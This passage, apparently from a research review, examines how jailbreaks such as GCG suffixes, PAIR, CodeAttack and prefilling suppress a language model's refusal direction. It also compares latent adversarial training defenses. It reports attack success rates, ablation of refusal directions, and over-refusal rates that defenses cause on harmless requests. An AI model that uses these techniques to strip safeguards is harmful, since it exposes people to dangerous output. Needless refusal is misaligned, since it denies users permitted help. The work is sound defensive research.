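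This measures how closely the whole activation still points along r once the jailbreak is in place, which is different from the cosine of a shift. It can fall because the refusal component shrinks or because the rest of the activation grows. For example, if the component is 3 and the activation has length 10, the cosine is 0.3, but if the length grows to 15 while the component stays at 3, the cosine drops to 0.2. This growth can also weaken refusal, because transformer layers rescale their input before using it, which shrinks the refusal component even though the jailbreak itself hasn't reduced it.

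The PAP result suggests that suppressing the component isn't always enough to make a model comply. PAP succeeded on only 2% to 8% of requests to the five undefended models in the study. Coalson and Hong don't say whether they measured only successful prompts. If they included all of them, most of the PAP prompts used to calculate the average drop failed. A model may keep refusing until the component falls below some threshold, or it may comply only if something else changes too.

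### What else jailbreaks have in common

The studies described so far chose the refusal direction in advance and tested whether jailbreaks moved along it. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, instead computed a separate vector for each type of jailbreak and compared the vectors. Each vector was the average difference between activations with and without the jailbreak at a middle layer. They began with 25 types and 352 harmful prompts, and concentrated on the types that worked well on their four models (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B).

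Most pairs of vectors had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. To test whether this similarity mattered, Ball's group took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a vector while the model answered. On average, vectors from a single type of jailbreak cut the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14% across all types. In three of the models, the vector from GCG's gibberish suffixes cut it to zero. Subtracting a random vector left it at 57% to 71%. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests raised the success rate to between 27% and 93%, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

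Jailbreaks that look very different share something that affects whether the model complies, and it may be more than the loss of the refusal direction. If two vectors each had a cosine of 0.4 with −r and nothing else in common, the cosine between them would be only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For one common direction to explain a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, each vector would need a cosine of about 0.63 to 0.77 with that direction. This comparison is rough because Yu's cosines come from different models. Some of the extra similarity may also be trivial, because most jailbreak prompts are longer than plain requests and many contain instructions about how to answer.

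Ball and colleagues also measured suppression directly, using what they call a harmfulness direction. They computed it from harmful and harmless questions at the end of the instruction, which is much the same as the usual estimate of the refusal direction. Successful jailbreaks lowered it in most models, though much less in MPT 7B. But the types that lowered it most weren't the most effective. Hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks caused one of the largest drops, yet succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests. A template that casts the model as an evil confidant caused a smaller drop in Qwen1.5 14B and succeeded on 97%. If suppression fully explained why jailbreaks work, we would expect the size of the drop to match the success rate more closely.

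### Predicting which jailbreaks will succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, for 10,800 attempts in total, and ran them on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations at the last token of the prompt, to predict whether an attempt would succeed, where guessing would be right half the time.

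When the training data included every type of attack, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two. Using the ten most successful attacks, Kirch's group then tested probes on an attack left out of training. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The group concludes that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt. Accuracy on new attacks stayed higher only in Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

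This is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it appears. Success rates varied greatly between attack methods. On Ministral 8B, the best method succeeded over 90% of the time, while the median was 26%. A probe could therefore do well by learning to recognize the methods that usually work, which wouldn't help it on a new method even if all the attacks suppressed the same direction. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist that their probes failed to find.

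When the probes were also used to edit activations, those that could learn curved boundaries changed the models' compliance more than linear ones did, while leaving general knowledge about the same. A single direction may therefore miss some of what makes a jailbreak work, but neither experiment tested whether restoring the refusal component would stop the attacks.

### Harmfulness and refusal, token by token

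Measuring harmfulness and refusal separately inside the model gives more direct evidence that jailbreaks work through distinct mechanisms. *HARC* did this for three kinds of successful jailbreak, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. DAN, a human-written template that gives the model a persona, suppressed refusal but left harmfulness intact. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as computer code, suppressed both. Consistent with the DAN result, Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without greatly changing the model's judgment of harm.

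PAIR had the opposite effect to DAN. It suppressed harmfulness, but the refusal direction was active. This conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues and of Coalson and Hong, who found that PAIR weakened the refusal direction.

Some of the conflict may come from where the researchers measured. Yu's group computed their refusal direction at the last token of the user's turn. The *HARC* team measured harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the formatting tokens after it, as Zhao's group had. What Yu's group call refusal may therefore overlap with what the *HARC* team call harmfulness. If so, both saw PAIR weaken much the same signal.

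The angle between the two directions also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27, where *HARC* compared the attacks. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers could easily mistake two mechanisms for one.

The suppression didn't last once the model began answering. When activations were averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer, both signals had returned to about the level of ordinary harmful answers under DAN and PAIR, but had recovered only partly under CodeAttack. The models continued their harmful answers despite this recovery.

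In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the signal develops within the prompt. They paired harmful and harmless requests that differ in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake", and copied activations from the harmful request into the model's processing of the harmless one. If the model then refused, the copied activations were enough to cause refusal. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest just after the harmful word, in the middle layers. It weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one.

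A suffix can't change the activations at the tokens before it, because this kind of transformer computes each token's activations only from that token and earlier ones. An attack that adds text after the request can therefore only affect activations at later tokens, for example by drawing attention away from the request, as the suffix in Arditi's experiment did. So the refusal signal can be weak at the last token but still strong earlier in the prompt.

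Hu's group used this to build a detector that reads activations across the whole prompt. They trained it without examples of the attacks and set it to flag 10% of harmless prompts from a test full of dangerous-sounding questions. It caught 85% to 97% of GCG prompts in three models, while a linear probe caught 64% to 83%. It also caught at least 98% of AutoDAN prompts, even though these don't simply add text to the end. This shows that some sign of harm survives these attacks, but because the detector learned its own features, it doesn't show that the sign is the refusal direction.

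Latent adversarial training could use internal signs of harm that remain after an attack, but a single CodeAttack prompt can weaken the model's signals of both harmfulness and refusal.

### Which attacks researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest for the four attacks in the restoration test, and much thinner for others.

| Attack | Does it weaken the refusal direction? | Does restoring the component stop it? |
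|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | Yes, in three studies | Mostly |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | Yes in two studies, no in *HARC* | Mostly |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | Yes, in two studies | Mostly |
| Human templates | Yes, in three studies | Mostly |
| Persuasion (PAP) and scrambled word order (FlipAttack) | Yes, on average | Untested |
| Requests disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Yes, along with harmfulness | Untested |
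| Encoded text, such as Base64 | Unclear | Untested |
| Multi-turn conversations | Unclear | Untested |

Encoded text may work differently from the attacks in the first four rows. Base64 turns a message into a string of letters and digits that must be decoded to be understood. Hu and colleagues warn that a model may not produce a refusal signal if it doesn't recognize the harm in such a prompt. The jailbreak would then have no signal to suppress, and training a model to refuse without its refusal direction might not help. Ball's group left out encoded prompts.

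These measurements also left out multi-turn attacks, which are hard to study with the same methods. To measure a shift, researchers compare a jailbreak prompt with the same request without the jailbreak. In a gradual conversation, the harmful request may never appear in one piece, so there is no obvious prompt to use for comparison. The refusal component could also fall a little with each turn, and a measurement taken only at the end would miss that gradual decline.

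These experiments also leave out reasoning models, which reason in a separate stage before answering, and most of the models tested have 14 billion parameters or fewer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model's written reasoning strongly affected compliance. A measurement at the end of the prompt comes before that reasoning, so researchers would need to follow the refusal signal through the reasoning text as well.

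## Training experiments against known attacks

Step 3 of the durability argument is that a model can learn to refuse by other means if developers disturb its usual refusal signal during training. Researchers test this by training models this way and then attacking them with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

The experiments follow a similar procedure. Researchers start with a chat model that already refuses most plainly harmful requests, and pair a few thousand harmful requests with refusals. While the model processes a request, they change its activations to make compliance more likely, and train it to refuse despite the change. They also train it to answer harmless requests helpfully. Most teams use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that requires fewer computing resources because it trains small matrices added to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged.

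### Searching for a disturbance with gradients

Casper and colleagues' original LAT searches for the change in activations that most raises the loss on the desired answer, regardless of what the model writes instead. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that in Casper and colleagues' tests on text generation, LAT sometimes helped models forget hidden triggers planted by poisoned training data.

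The targeted LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues aims at a specific harmful answer. For each request, it looks for the change δ, within a size limit, that maximizes

log p(harmful answer | request, h + δ)

where h is the activation and p is the probability that the model assigns. The search computes a gradient, moves δ a little way along it, and repeats.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), developed by Xhonneux's group, disturbs the model earlier, at its embeddings, the lists of numbers it looks up for the input tokens before the first layer. Real text can produce only the embeddings in the model's vocabulary, but CAT can also use values in between. It adjusts the embeddings in ten gradient steps to make a harmful answer more likely, moving each by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. It then trains the model to be more likely to answer "Sorry, I can't do that" and less likely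 to give the harmful answer. A variant called CAPO uses no harmless conversations, but its loss function discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

The group tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. In Mistral 7B, CAT lowered the success rate of GCG suffixes from 87.5% to 17.5% and that of AutoDAN from 65% to zero, but it lowered that of PAIR, the rewriting attack, only from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO lowered PAIR's success rate to 7.5%, but the model then refused about a third of a set of harmless commands. On Gemma, CAPO did not improve robustness when the group ran it without any disturbance.

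Some of the apparent robustness in such models comes from the wording of the training data. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2, the method based on GCG suffixes, refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they rephrased it as a polite question. Rephrasing harmful requests had the same effect. The group saw this pattern in their own models too. The training requests were mostly commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse commands.

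### Removing the refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the method of Yu and colleagues, replaces the gradient search with a direct calculation:

1. Every four training steps, compute the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests.
2. For about half of the harmful requests, remove this direction from the activations in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
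3. Train the model to refuse all the harmful requests, with or without the removal, and to answer the harmless ones.

The direction has to be recomputed because training changes the model's activations. This takes little extra computation. The 64 requests average out to 16 per step, or half a batch of 32, so ReFAT needs one and a half forward passes for every one in ordinary fine-tuning. The direction is removed only during training.

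Yu's group trained models on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. They then attacked them with 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with attack success rates in the first four columns of figures.

| Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Direct ablation | XSTest questions answered | Forward/backward passes |
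|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | none |
| Refusals, no disturbance | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% | 1/1 |
| R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% | 2,566/6 |
| CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% | 11/11 |
| Targeted LAT | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% | 11/11 |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 1.5/1 |

The second row is the most useful comparison for step 3 because that model trained on the same data as ReFAT but without the ablation. Ordinary refusal training barely affected the success of GCG and PAIR, while ReFAT cut both by more than half. The ReFAT model must have acquired some way of refusing that ordinary training didn't provide. Yu's group saw a sign of this under ablation, when the model often began its answers in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined.

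ReFAT's advantage under direct ablation is unsurprising, since it trained on ablation. If jailbreak prompts work mainly by suppressing the refusal direction, the models that best withstand ablation should also best withstand prompts. PAIR fits this prediction, with all six rows in the same order as for ablation. GCG doesn't, because targeted LAT withstood it best despite doing worse under ablation than every other method except plain refusal training. The comparison with LAT is imperfect because the researchers used a model released by Sheshadri's group rather than training one on their own data.

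The group also tested AutoDAN and human templates, but these attacks rarely succeeded against Llama 3 even without ReFAT (2.1% and 7.1%), so they are weak tests of the defense. Mistral 7B was more vulnerable initially, and ReFAT lowered attack success rates on it from 63.5% to 16.6% for GCG, 69.7% to 21.8% for PAIR, 77.4% to 28.5% for AutoDAN and 72.9% to 6.5% for human templates.

### Whether ablation is close to the worst case

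Adversarial training protects best when it uses the worst disturbance available. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction comes close to this, so ReFAT doesn't need to search for the worst disturbance. To support this, they applied the refusal direction and 99 random vectors of the same length to the model's activations on harmful requests, then ranked them by how far each shifted the model from refusal toward compliance. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

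This test is weak because a random vector in thousands of dimensions usually has little overlap with the most damaging direction. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with the most damaging one. The highest cosine among 99 random directions would usually be about 0.04. If small disturbances have roughly proportional effects, a direction with a cosine of 0.1 would almost always do more damage than any of the 99, even though just 1% of its squared length lay along the most damaging direction.

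The test therefore shows that the refusal direction matters far more than a random one, which the ablation experiments had already established. A better comparison would have been a perturbation of the same norm found by gradient search, as in LAT.

Some GCG suffixes still beat ReFAT. Yu's group noticed that these suffixes often pushed the model into slang or another language, such as Italian. The group suggests that the harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform, and recommends a more varied set. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, so a poor estimate of the direction may not be the whole explanation. The model also learned its replacement way of refusing from the same training data, and that way of refusing might be tied to standard English.

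### Random and selective removal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, make the removal less predictable. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. For each training example, it randomly picks about half of the layers, then about half of the token positions within those layers, and removes the direction only there. The positions include those in the answer, so the model also has to recover while it is writing.

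DeepRefusal also trains the model on examples in which the answer already begins with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, and the model must stop and refuse. This prepares it for prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the start of the model's reply.

By training Llama 3 8B with and without each part, Xie's group produced some of the most informative results in this literature:

| Training | GCG | CodeAttack | Direct ablation | Prefilling |
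|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 62.0% | 58.8% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 50.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With ablation | 50.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| With both | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The model that trained with ablation alone became immune to ablation, but GCG still succeeded against it half the time. If GCG only suppressed the refusal direction, that model should have resisted it. Combining the two kinds of training nearly eliminated the attack, perhaps because GCG both weakens refusal and gets the model to start its reply by complying. The result for CodeAttack, which disguises requests as computer code, was closer to what the durability argument implies, since training with ablation alone stopped most of these attacks.

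DeepRefusal worked less well on some other models. It lowered CodeAttack's success rate only from 86.5% to 73.5% in Mistral 7B, and direct ablation still worked on 36.9% of requests in Llama 2 7B. But the method did well against prompts in other languages. French prompts succeeded against Llama 3 8B 22.3% of the time before training and 0.2% afterward, and the rates for Tamil, Marathi, Malayalam and Chinese all fell below 1%.

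More frequent removal made the model more robust but also more cautious. At the setting Xie and colleagues recommend, Llama 3 refused 28.5% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, compared with 20% when they trained it on harmful openings without removal. When they applied removal at every layer and position, the figure rose to 49.5%.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, use a more selective removal, in a method called LATPC. They pair harmful requests with harmless ones, subtract the activations, and check how much each entry of the difference varies from pair to pair. They keep only the most consistent entries and subtract their average during training:

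h′ = h − λ (M ⊙ D)

D is the average difference, M has a 1 for each kept entry and a 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ sets the strength.

While the model is in use, LATPC also runs a simple classifier at each layer to detect requests that only sound harmful, and shifts their activations toward those of harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced over-refusal from 52.3% to 36.2%, although the group's main results give the final figure as 26.2%.

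The correction had a stranger effect on a prompt-search attack called Adaptive Attack. Yi's group ran it as a standard benchmark, so this is still a static evaluation. The attack succeeded against Llama 3 67.9% of the time without the correction and 13.8% with it, so most of the protection came from a mechanism meant to reduce refusals. In Mistral, the correction raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. Llama 3's protection also depended on the test set. The attack succeeded 63% of the time against the same trained model when the group took the harmful requests from AdvBench, another standard set, instead of HarmBench.

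### Circuit breakers

LAT disturbs a model's internal states and trains it to refuse anyway. Circuit-breaker training, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead pushes the internal states that accompany harmful answers away from their original pattern. When the model starts to produce something harmful, its processing breaks down and it tends to write nonsense.

This approach doesn't depend on the refusal direction, so it could in principle work even when a jailbreak has completely suppressed refusal. In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, direct ablation succeeded only 1.2% of the time and GCG never succeeded. But when they ablated the direction from the original model instead of the trained one, 48% of attacks succeeded. CodeAttack succeeded 45.7% of the time. On Llama 2 7B, GCG still worked on 24% of requests.

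The nonsense makes such models hard to evaluate, so Yi's group left out their attack success rates. Xie's group report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3's score on school mathematics from 75.4 to 42.8. But the same table gives Mistral identical scores in both mathematics and general knowledge, so the Llama 3 figures may be a copying error.

### Training on many disturbances at once

Chen and colleagues argue that the earlier methods train a model against too few kinds of failure. Targeted LAT pushes the model toward one fixed answer, and ReFAT's ablation mostly produces plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and replies in other languages.

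Their target-free LAT searches for 64 disturbances together, without specifying what the model should say under any of them. It adds each one to the activations at layer 10 and measures the resulting shift at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful requests. The search maximizes the nuclear norm of the 64 shifts, which is the sum of the singular values of the matrix they form. The norm is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of (3, 0) have a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a nuclear norm of 6.

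This objective does not measure harm, so a large shift does not necessarily produce a harmful answer. In one run, 17% of outputs were harmful under the initial random disturbances, and about 70% were harmful after two steps of the search. Some disturbances led the model to answer in code, some in role-play and some in other languages. The model was then trained to refuse harmful requests under all these disturbances, and to answer harmless ones as the original model would.

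Chen's group compared this method with targeted LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and distributional adversarial training. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) proposed the last of these in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They believe the main problem is a narrow set of training prompts, and they point out that models that withstand optimized attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. LAT searches thoroughly around each training prompt, but not around prompts missing from the training set. Their method therefore uses a language model that can work backward from a harmful answer to generate varied prompts that might have led to it. It then applies CAT to the most effective ones.

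The table below shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The attack columns give the average harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100, so these scores aren't comparable with the success rates given earlier. TAP is a rewriting attack, and CodeChameleon hides the request in code. The last column shows over-refusal on OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Over-refusal |
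|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.7 | 9.1 | 18.7 | 29.9% |
| DeepRefusal | 4.0 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 32.3% |
| Distributional | 3.3 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

The four older methods all made the GCG and TAP attacks much less successful but hardly affected CodeChameleon, and the same was true in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. As with encoded text, the models may not have detected the harm at all. Target-free LAT did much better against CodeChameleon, possibly because some of its disturbances produced answers in code. But targeted LAT did slightly better on Llama 3 against prompts that include example answers, and ReFAT caused less over-refusal in Mistral.

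A controlled experiment on Qwen suggests that the variety of disturbances caused the improvement. Training on the 64 most dissimilar disturbances from a set of 512 worked as well as training on all of them, and both worked better than using one disturbance aimed at a fixed answer. The search also takes little compute. Ten forward and ten backward passes produce 64 disturbances, or about 0.3 passes each, compared with 1 for ReFAT and 20 for targeted LAT. But the search needs about 64 times as much memory for activations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors to activations explores only simple changes near a model's normal states, while real jailbreaks may cause more complicated ones.

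*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also searches for varied disturbances without relying on examples of jailbreaks. It uses these disturbances to train a steering mechanism that pushes suspicious activations back toward refusal while the model runs. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six families of attack.

### How well the results agree

Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they "could not reliably reproduce its reported results". Two other teams got their own versions to work, but with different results. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B from four teams.

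| Team and attack | Untrained | Targeted LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, PAIR | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Yi and colleagues, PAIR (HarmBench) | 62.4% | 11.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi and colleagues, PAIR (AdvBench) | 78.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| Coalson and Hong, PAIR | 18.5% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues, GCG | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Yi and colleagues, GCG (HarmBench) | 20.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
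| Xie and colleagues, GCG | 24.0% | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Coalson and Hong, GCG | 17.5% | 4.5% | Not tested |

Both defenses helped in every test, but their ranking against PAIR reversed between the first two rows, and they nearly tied in the third. The rate for the untrained model ranged from 18.5% to 78%, so the choice of requests, judge and attack settings can matter more than the choice of defense. The match between PAIR and direct ablation in the results from Yu's group may therefore be a coincidence.

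The success rate of direct ablation varied just as widely. Against Llama 3 without adversarial training, it was 53.3% in the ReFAT experiments and 92.5% in those of Xie's group, who seem to have used a stronger form of ablation. When Xie's group trained a model with a version of their own method that continually updated the directions, as ReFAT does, ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of requests. The 10.4% success rate reported against ReFAT might be higher under the same attack.

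The evidence on over-refusal has changed the most. Yu and colleagues found almost none with ReFAT, which answered 97.6% of XSTest questions. They also found refusals on at most 0.1% of questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. But MMLU's exam questions rarely sound dangerous, and the training data included other questions from XSTest. On OR-Bench, Yi's group found that ReFAT raised Llama 3's over-refusal rate from about 10% to 29.2%, and Chen's group found an increase to 29.9%. For targeted LAT, the two groups found rates of 44.6% and 38.4%, respectively. Results also conflict on the same test, since Yu's group found that targeted LAT answered 98% of XSTest questions, while Coalson and Hong found 60%.

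### What a static evaluation can establish

Despite these disagreements, the experiments give good evidence that LAT generalizes to some attacks left out of training. Coalson and Hong ran six attacks on five models and re-optimized three of the attacks against each trained model. On average, the attacks succeeded about 28% of the time without LAT and 2.1% of the time after targeted LAT. This supports step 3 and durability in the sense of resisting unseen attacks, at least when those attacks resemble GCG and PAIR more than CodeChameleon.

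The same figures can't show that a model is safe from someone who studies the defense. An attack success rate is a minimum for what attackers can achieve, because a better attack may exist. Small samples add uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 40 test requests, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

Running an old attack against a new model also doesn't make the attack adaptive. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer compliantly, which works because most models then carry on. DeepRefusal trains models to break off after such an opening, and ReFAT's models often do so too. GCG can then find such a suffix and still get no harmful answer. Its failure shows that this approach no longer works, but an attacker who knew about the defense would look for a different one.

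The attacks weren't always entirely unseen, either. Yu's group used no jailbreak prompts in ReFAT's training data, but attack results still influenced the final model. The group chose the settings by comparing versions on a small set of harmful requests, and stopped after one pass through the data because longer training raised the average attack success rate.

The named attacks in these experiments all put the harmful request into a single prompt, so the experiments don't show whether LAT would help against multi-turn attacks.

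## How training changes the representation of refusal

A model that resists more jailbreaks after latent adversarial training may have learned to refuse without depending on a single direction, as step 3 of the durability argument requires, or it may have only moved refusal to a new direction. In the second case, the added resistance would last only until someone found the new direction. Researchers distinguish these outcomes by recomputing the refusal direction from the trained model, ablating it, and checking whether the model still refuses.

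### Old and new directions

Xie and colleagues tested most of their trained models by separately ablating two refusal directions, one computed from the original chat model and one from the trained model itself. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers after each ablation.

| Model and training | Original model's direction | Trained model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, refusals only | 20.7% | 73.3% |
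| Llama 2 7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, targeted LAT | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal with less removal | 11.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |

DeepRefusal ablates the refusal direction at random places during training. After this training, Llama 2 no longer depended on its old direction but depended partly on a new one. Targeted LAT left Llama 3 about as dependent on the old direction as before. DeepRefusal made Llama 3 resist both ablations, but only when training ablated the direction at enough places. Training ablated it at about 9% of all combinations of layer and token in the fourth row and about 25% in the last row.

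A failed ablation can also mean that the researchers estimated the direction badly, as apparently happened with circuit breakers. Xie's group therefore tried three other directions against DeepRefusal, including two constructed with methods from Wollschläger and colleagues, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. The group doesn't say whether it computed these directions from the trained model. Coalson and Hong also tested Llama 3 with DeepRefusal, and got harmful answers to 16.0% of requests with the difference in means and 37.5% with a direction found by gradient search.

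ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction as training changes it, but in tests by Yu and colleagues, ablation still worked afterward on 18.8% of requests to Gemma 7B and 21.1% of requests to Mistral 7B. When Xie's group tried recomputing the direction, the results were unstable and often failed to control refusal.

### Latent adversarial training in Llama 2

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B to see how LAT changes the activations. One was the chat model with Meta's ordinary safety tuning. They trained the other two further with Casper and colleagues' code, perturbing the embeddings in one and the residual stream at layer 4 in the other.

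For each version, they subtracted the activations for 100 harmless requests from those for 100 harmful ones, at the last token in layer 14. They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits the 100 differences into perpendicular components and gives each component's share of the total variation. If all the differences pointed the same way, the first component would account for 100% of the variation.

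| Version of Llama 2 7B | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% |

Abbas et al. have described the LAT model's encoding of refusal as both more distributed and more concentrated. It is more distributed because a second component now has a substantial share. But the first component also grew, and the combined share of all the others fell from about 46% to 26%. A large first component helps an attacker who ablates one direction, so "more concentrated" is the better description for judging that attack. Abbas et al. didn't ablate the second component, so that component may reflect some other difference between the two sets of requests and have little to do with refusal.

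They then ablated refusal directions while the models responded to 520 harmful requests. These figures are refusal rates, so higher is safer, unlike with the attack success rates above.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Own direction | Ordinary model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
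| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT protects a model against directions taken from other models but makes it more vulnerable to its own. The first column supports this clearly only when LAT is compared with embedding-space training. LAT differs from ordinary tuning by 3.5 percentage points, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

Testing the embedding-space model against its own direction also makes it look safer than it was, because the LAT model's direction was more effective and cut its refusal rate to 13.7%. An attacker can use whichever direction works best, and the LAT model's worked best against all three versions. Against that direction, the LAT model was the most robust of the three, although it still refused only about one request in six. LAT seems to have made refusal slightly harder to remove and the direction that removes it easier to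 estimate.

Ablation was still most effective at layer 14 in all three versions, so LAT had not moved refusal to another part of the network. LAT did seem to make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart in plots of the two largest components of the activations. But when Yi and colleagues applied their own form of latent training to Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, the two kinds of request stayed separate and jailbreak prompts moved further from the harmless ones. Such plots leave out the smaller components, so requests that overlap in them may still differ in those components.

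### Why refusal gathers in one direction

Refusals in training data tend to begin in the same way, and this may be part of the reason why models encode refusal so narrowly. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, works out the effect for the first token of the reply. The gradient at the last layer, which shows how the activation should change, is

g = W(p − e) = Wp − w

Here p lists the probability the model gives each possible first token, and e has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. W holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and w is the vector for the correct token. Training moves activations against the gradient, which moves them toward w. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for every harmful request in the training data toward the same vector.

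Labunets measures concentration by stable rank:

stable rank = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

The singular values are the lengths the decomposition assigns to its components. Stable rank is 1 if everything lies along one direction and 4 if it is spread evenly over four. For the list of correct first tokens, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 4 if the refusals are split evenly among four first tokens.

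To test whether varied refusal openings help, Labunets fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different first tokens in the refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across versions. Training stopped once each version refused about 60% of the time, so that the versions were comparable. With more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals. The experiment didn't include jailbreak prompts or ablating several directions at once, which might undo the benefit.

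The three Llama 2 models fit this pattern. Stable rank, which is roughly 1 divided by the first component's share, is 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for ordinary tuning and 2.3 for embedding-space training. The models' resistance to their own refusal directions increases in the same order, though with three models this could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, training a model to give one stock apology under every disturbance may concentrate refusal, even though the training is meant to protect it.

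Training on longer refusals may also make refusal harder to remove. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on extended refusals still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after the refusal direction was ablated, while refusal rates in the original models fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. Ablation also did more damage to the fine-tuned models' other abilities, which suggests that refusal had become entangled with them. The paper attributes the protection to a refusal signal spread over several dimensions, but removing one direction doesn't show how many others there are.

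### Training without ten directions

Coalson and Hong set out to build this kind of redundancy deliberately. They call ordinary safety training "fail-open", because a model that loses one refusal signal goes on to comply. Their alternative, fail-closed training, is meant to produce models that still refuse when part of the mechanism fails. It has four steps:

1. Use Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
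2. Ablate that direction and all those found earlier, at every layer and token, whenever the model processes a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in total.

The directions can overlap, so step 2 first replaces them with perpendicular directions q₁ to qₖ that span the same space, and then removes the component along each:

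h′ = h − q₁(q₁ · h) − q₂(q₂ · h) − … − qₖ(qₖ · h)

For comparison, Coalson and Hong trained a second version of Llama 3 8B in which each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could reuse the first direction once training moved to the second. They then ablated each model's directions cumulatively, from the first alone to all ten. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 1% in the jointly trained model and from 0% to 97% in the comparison model.

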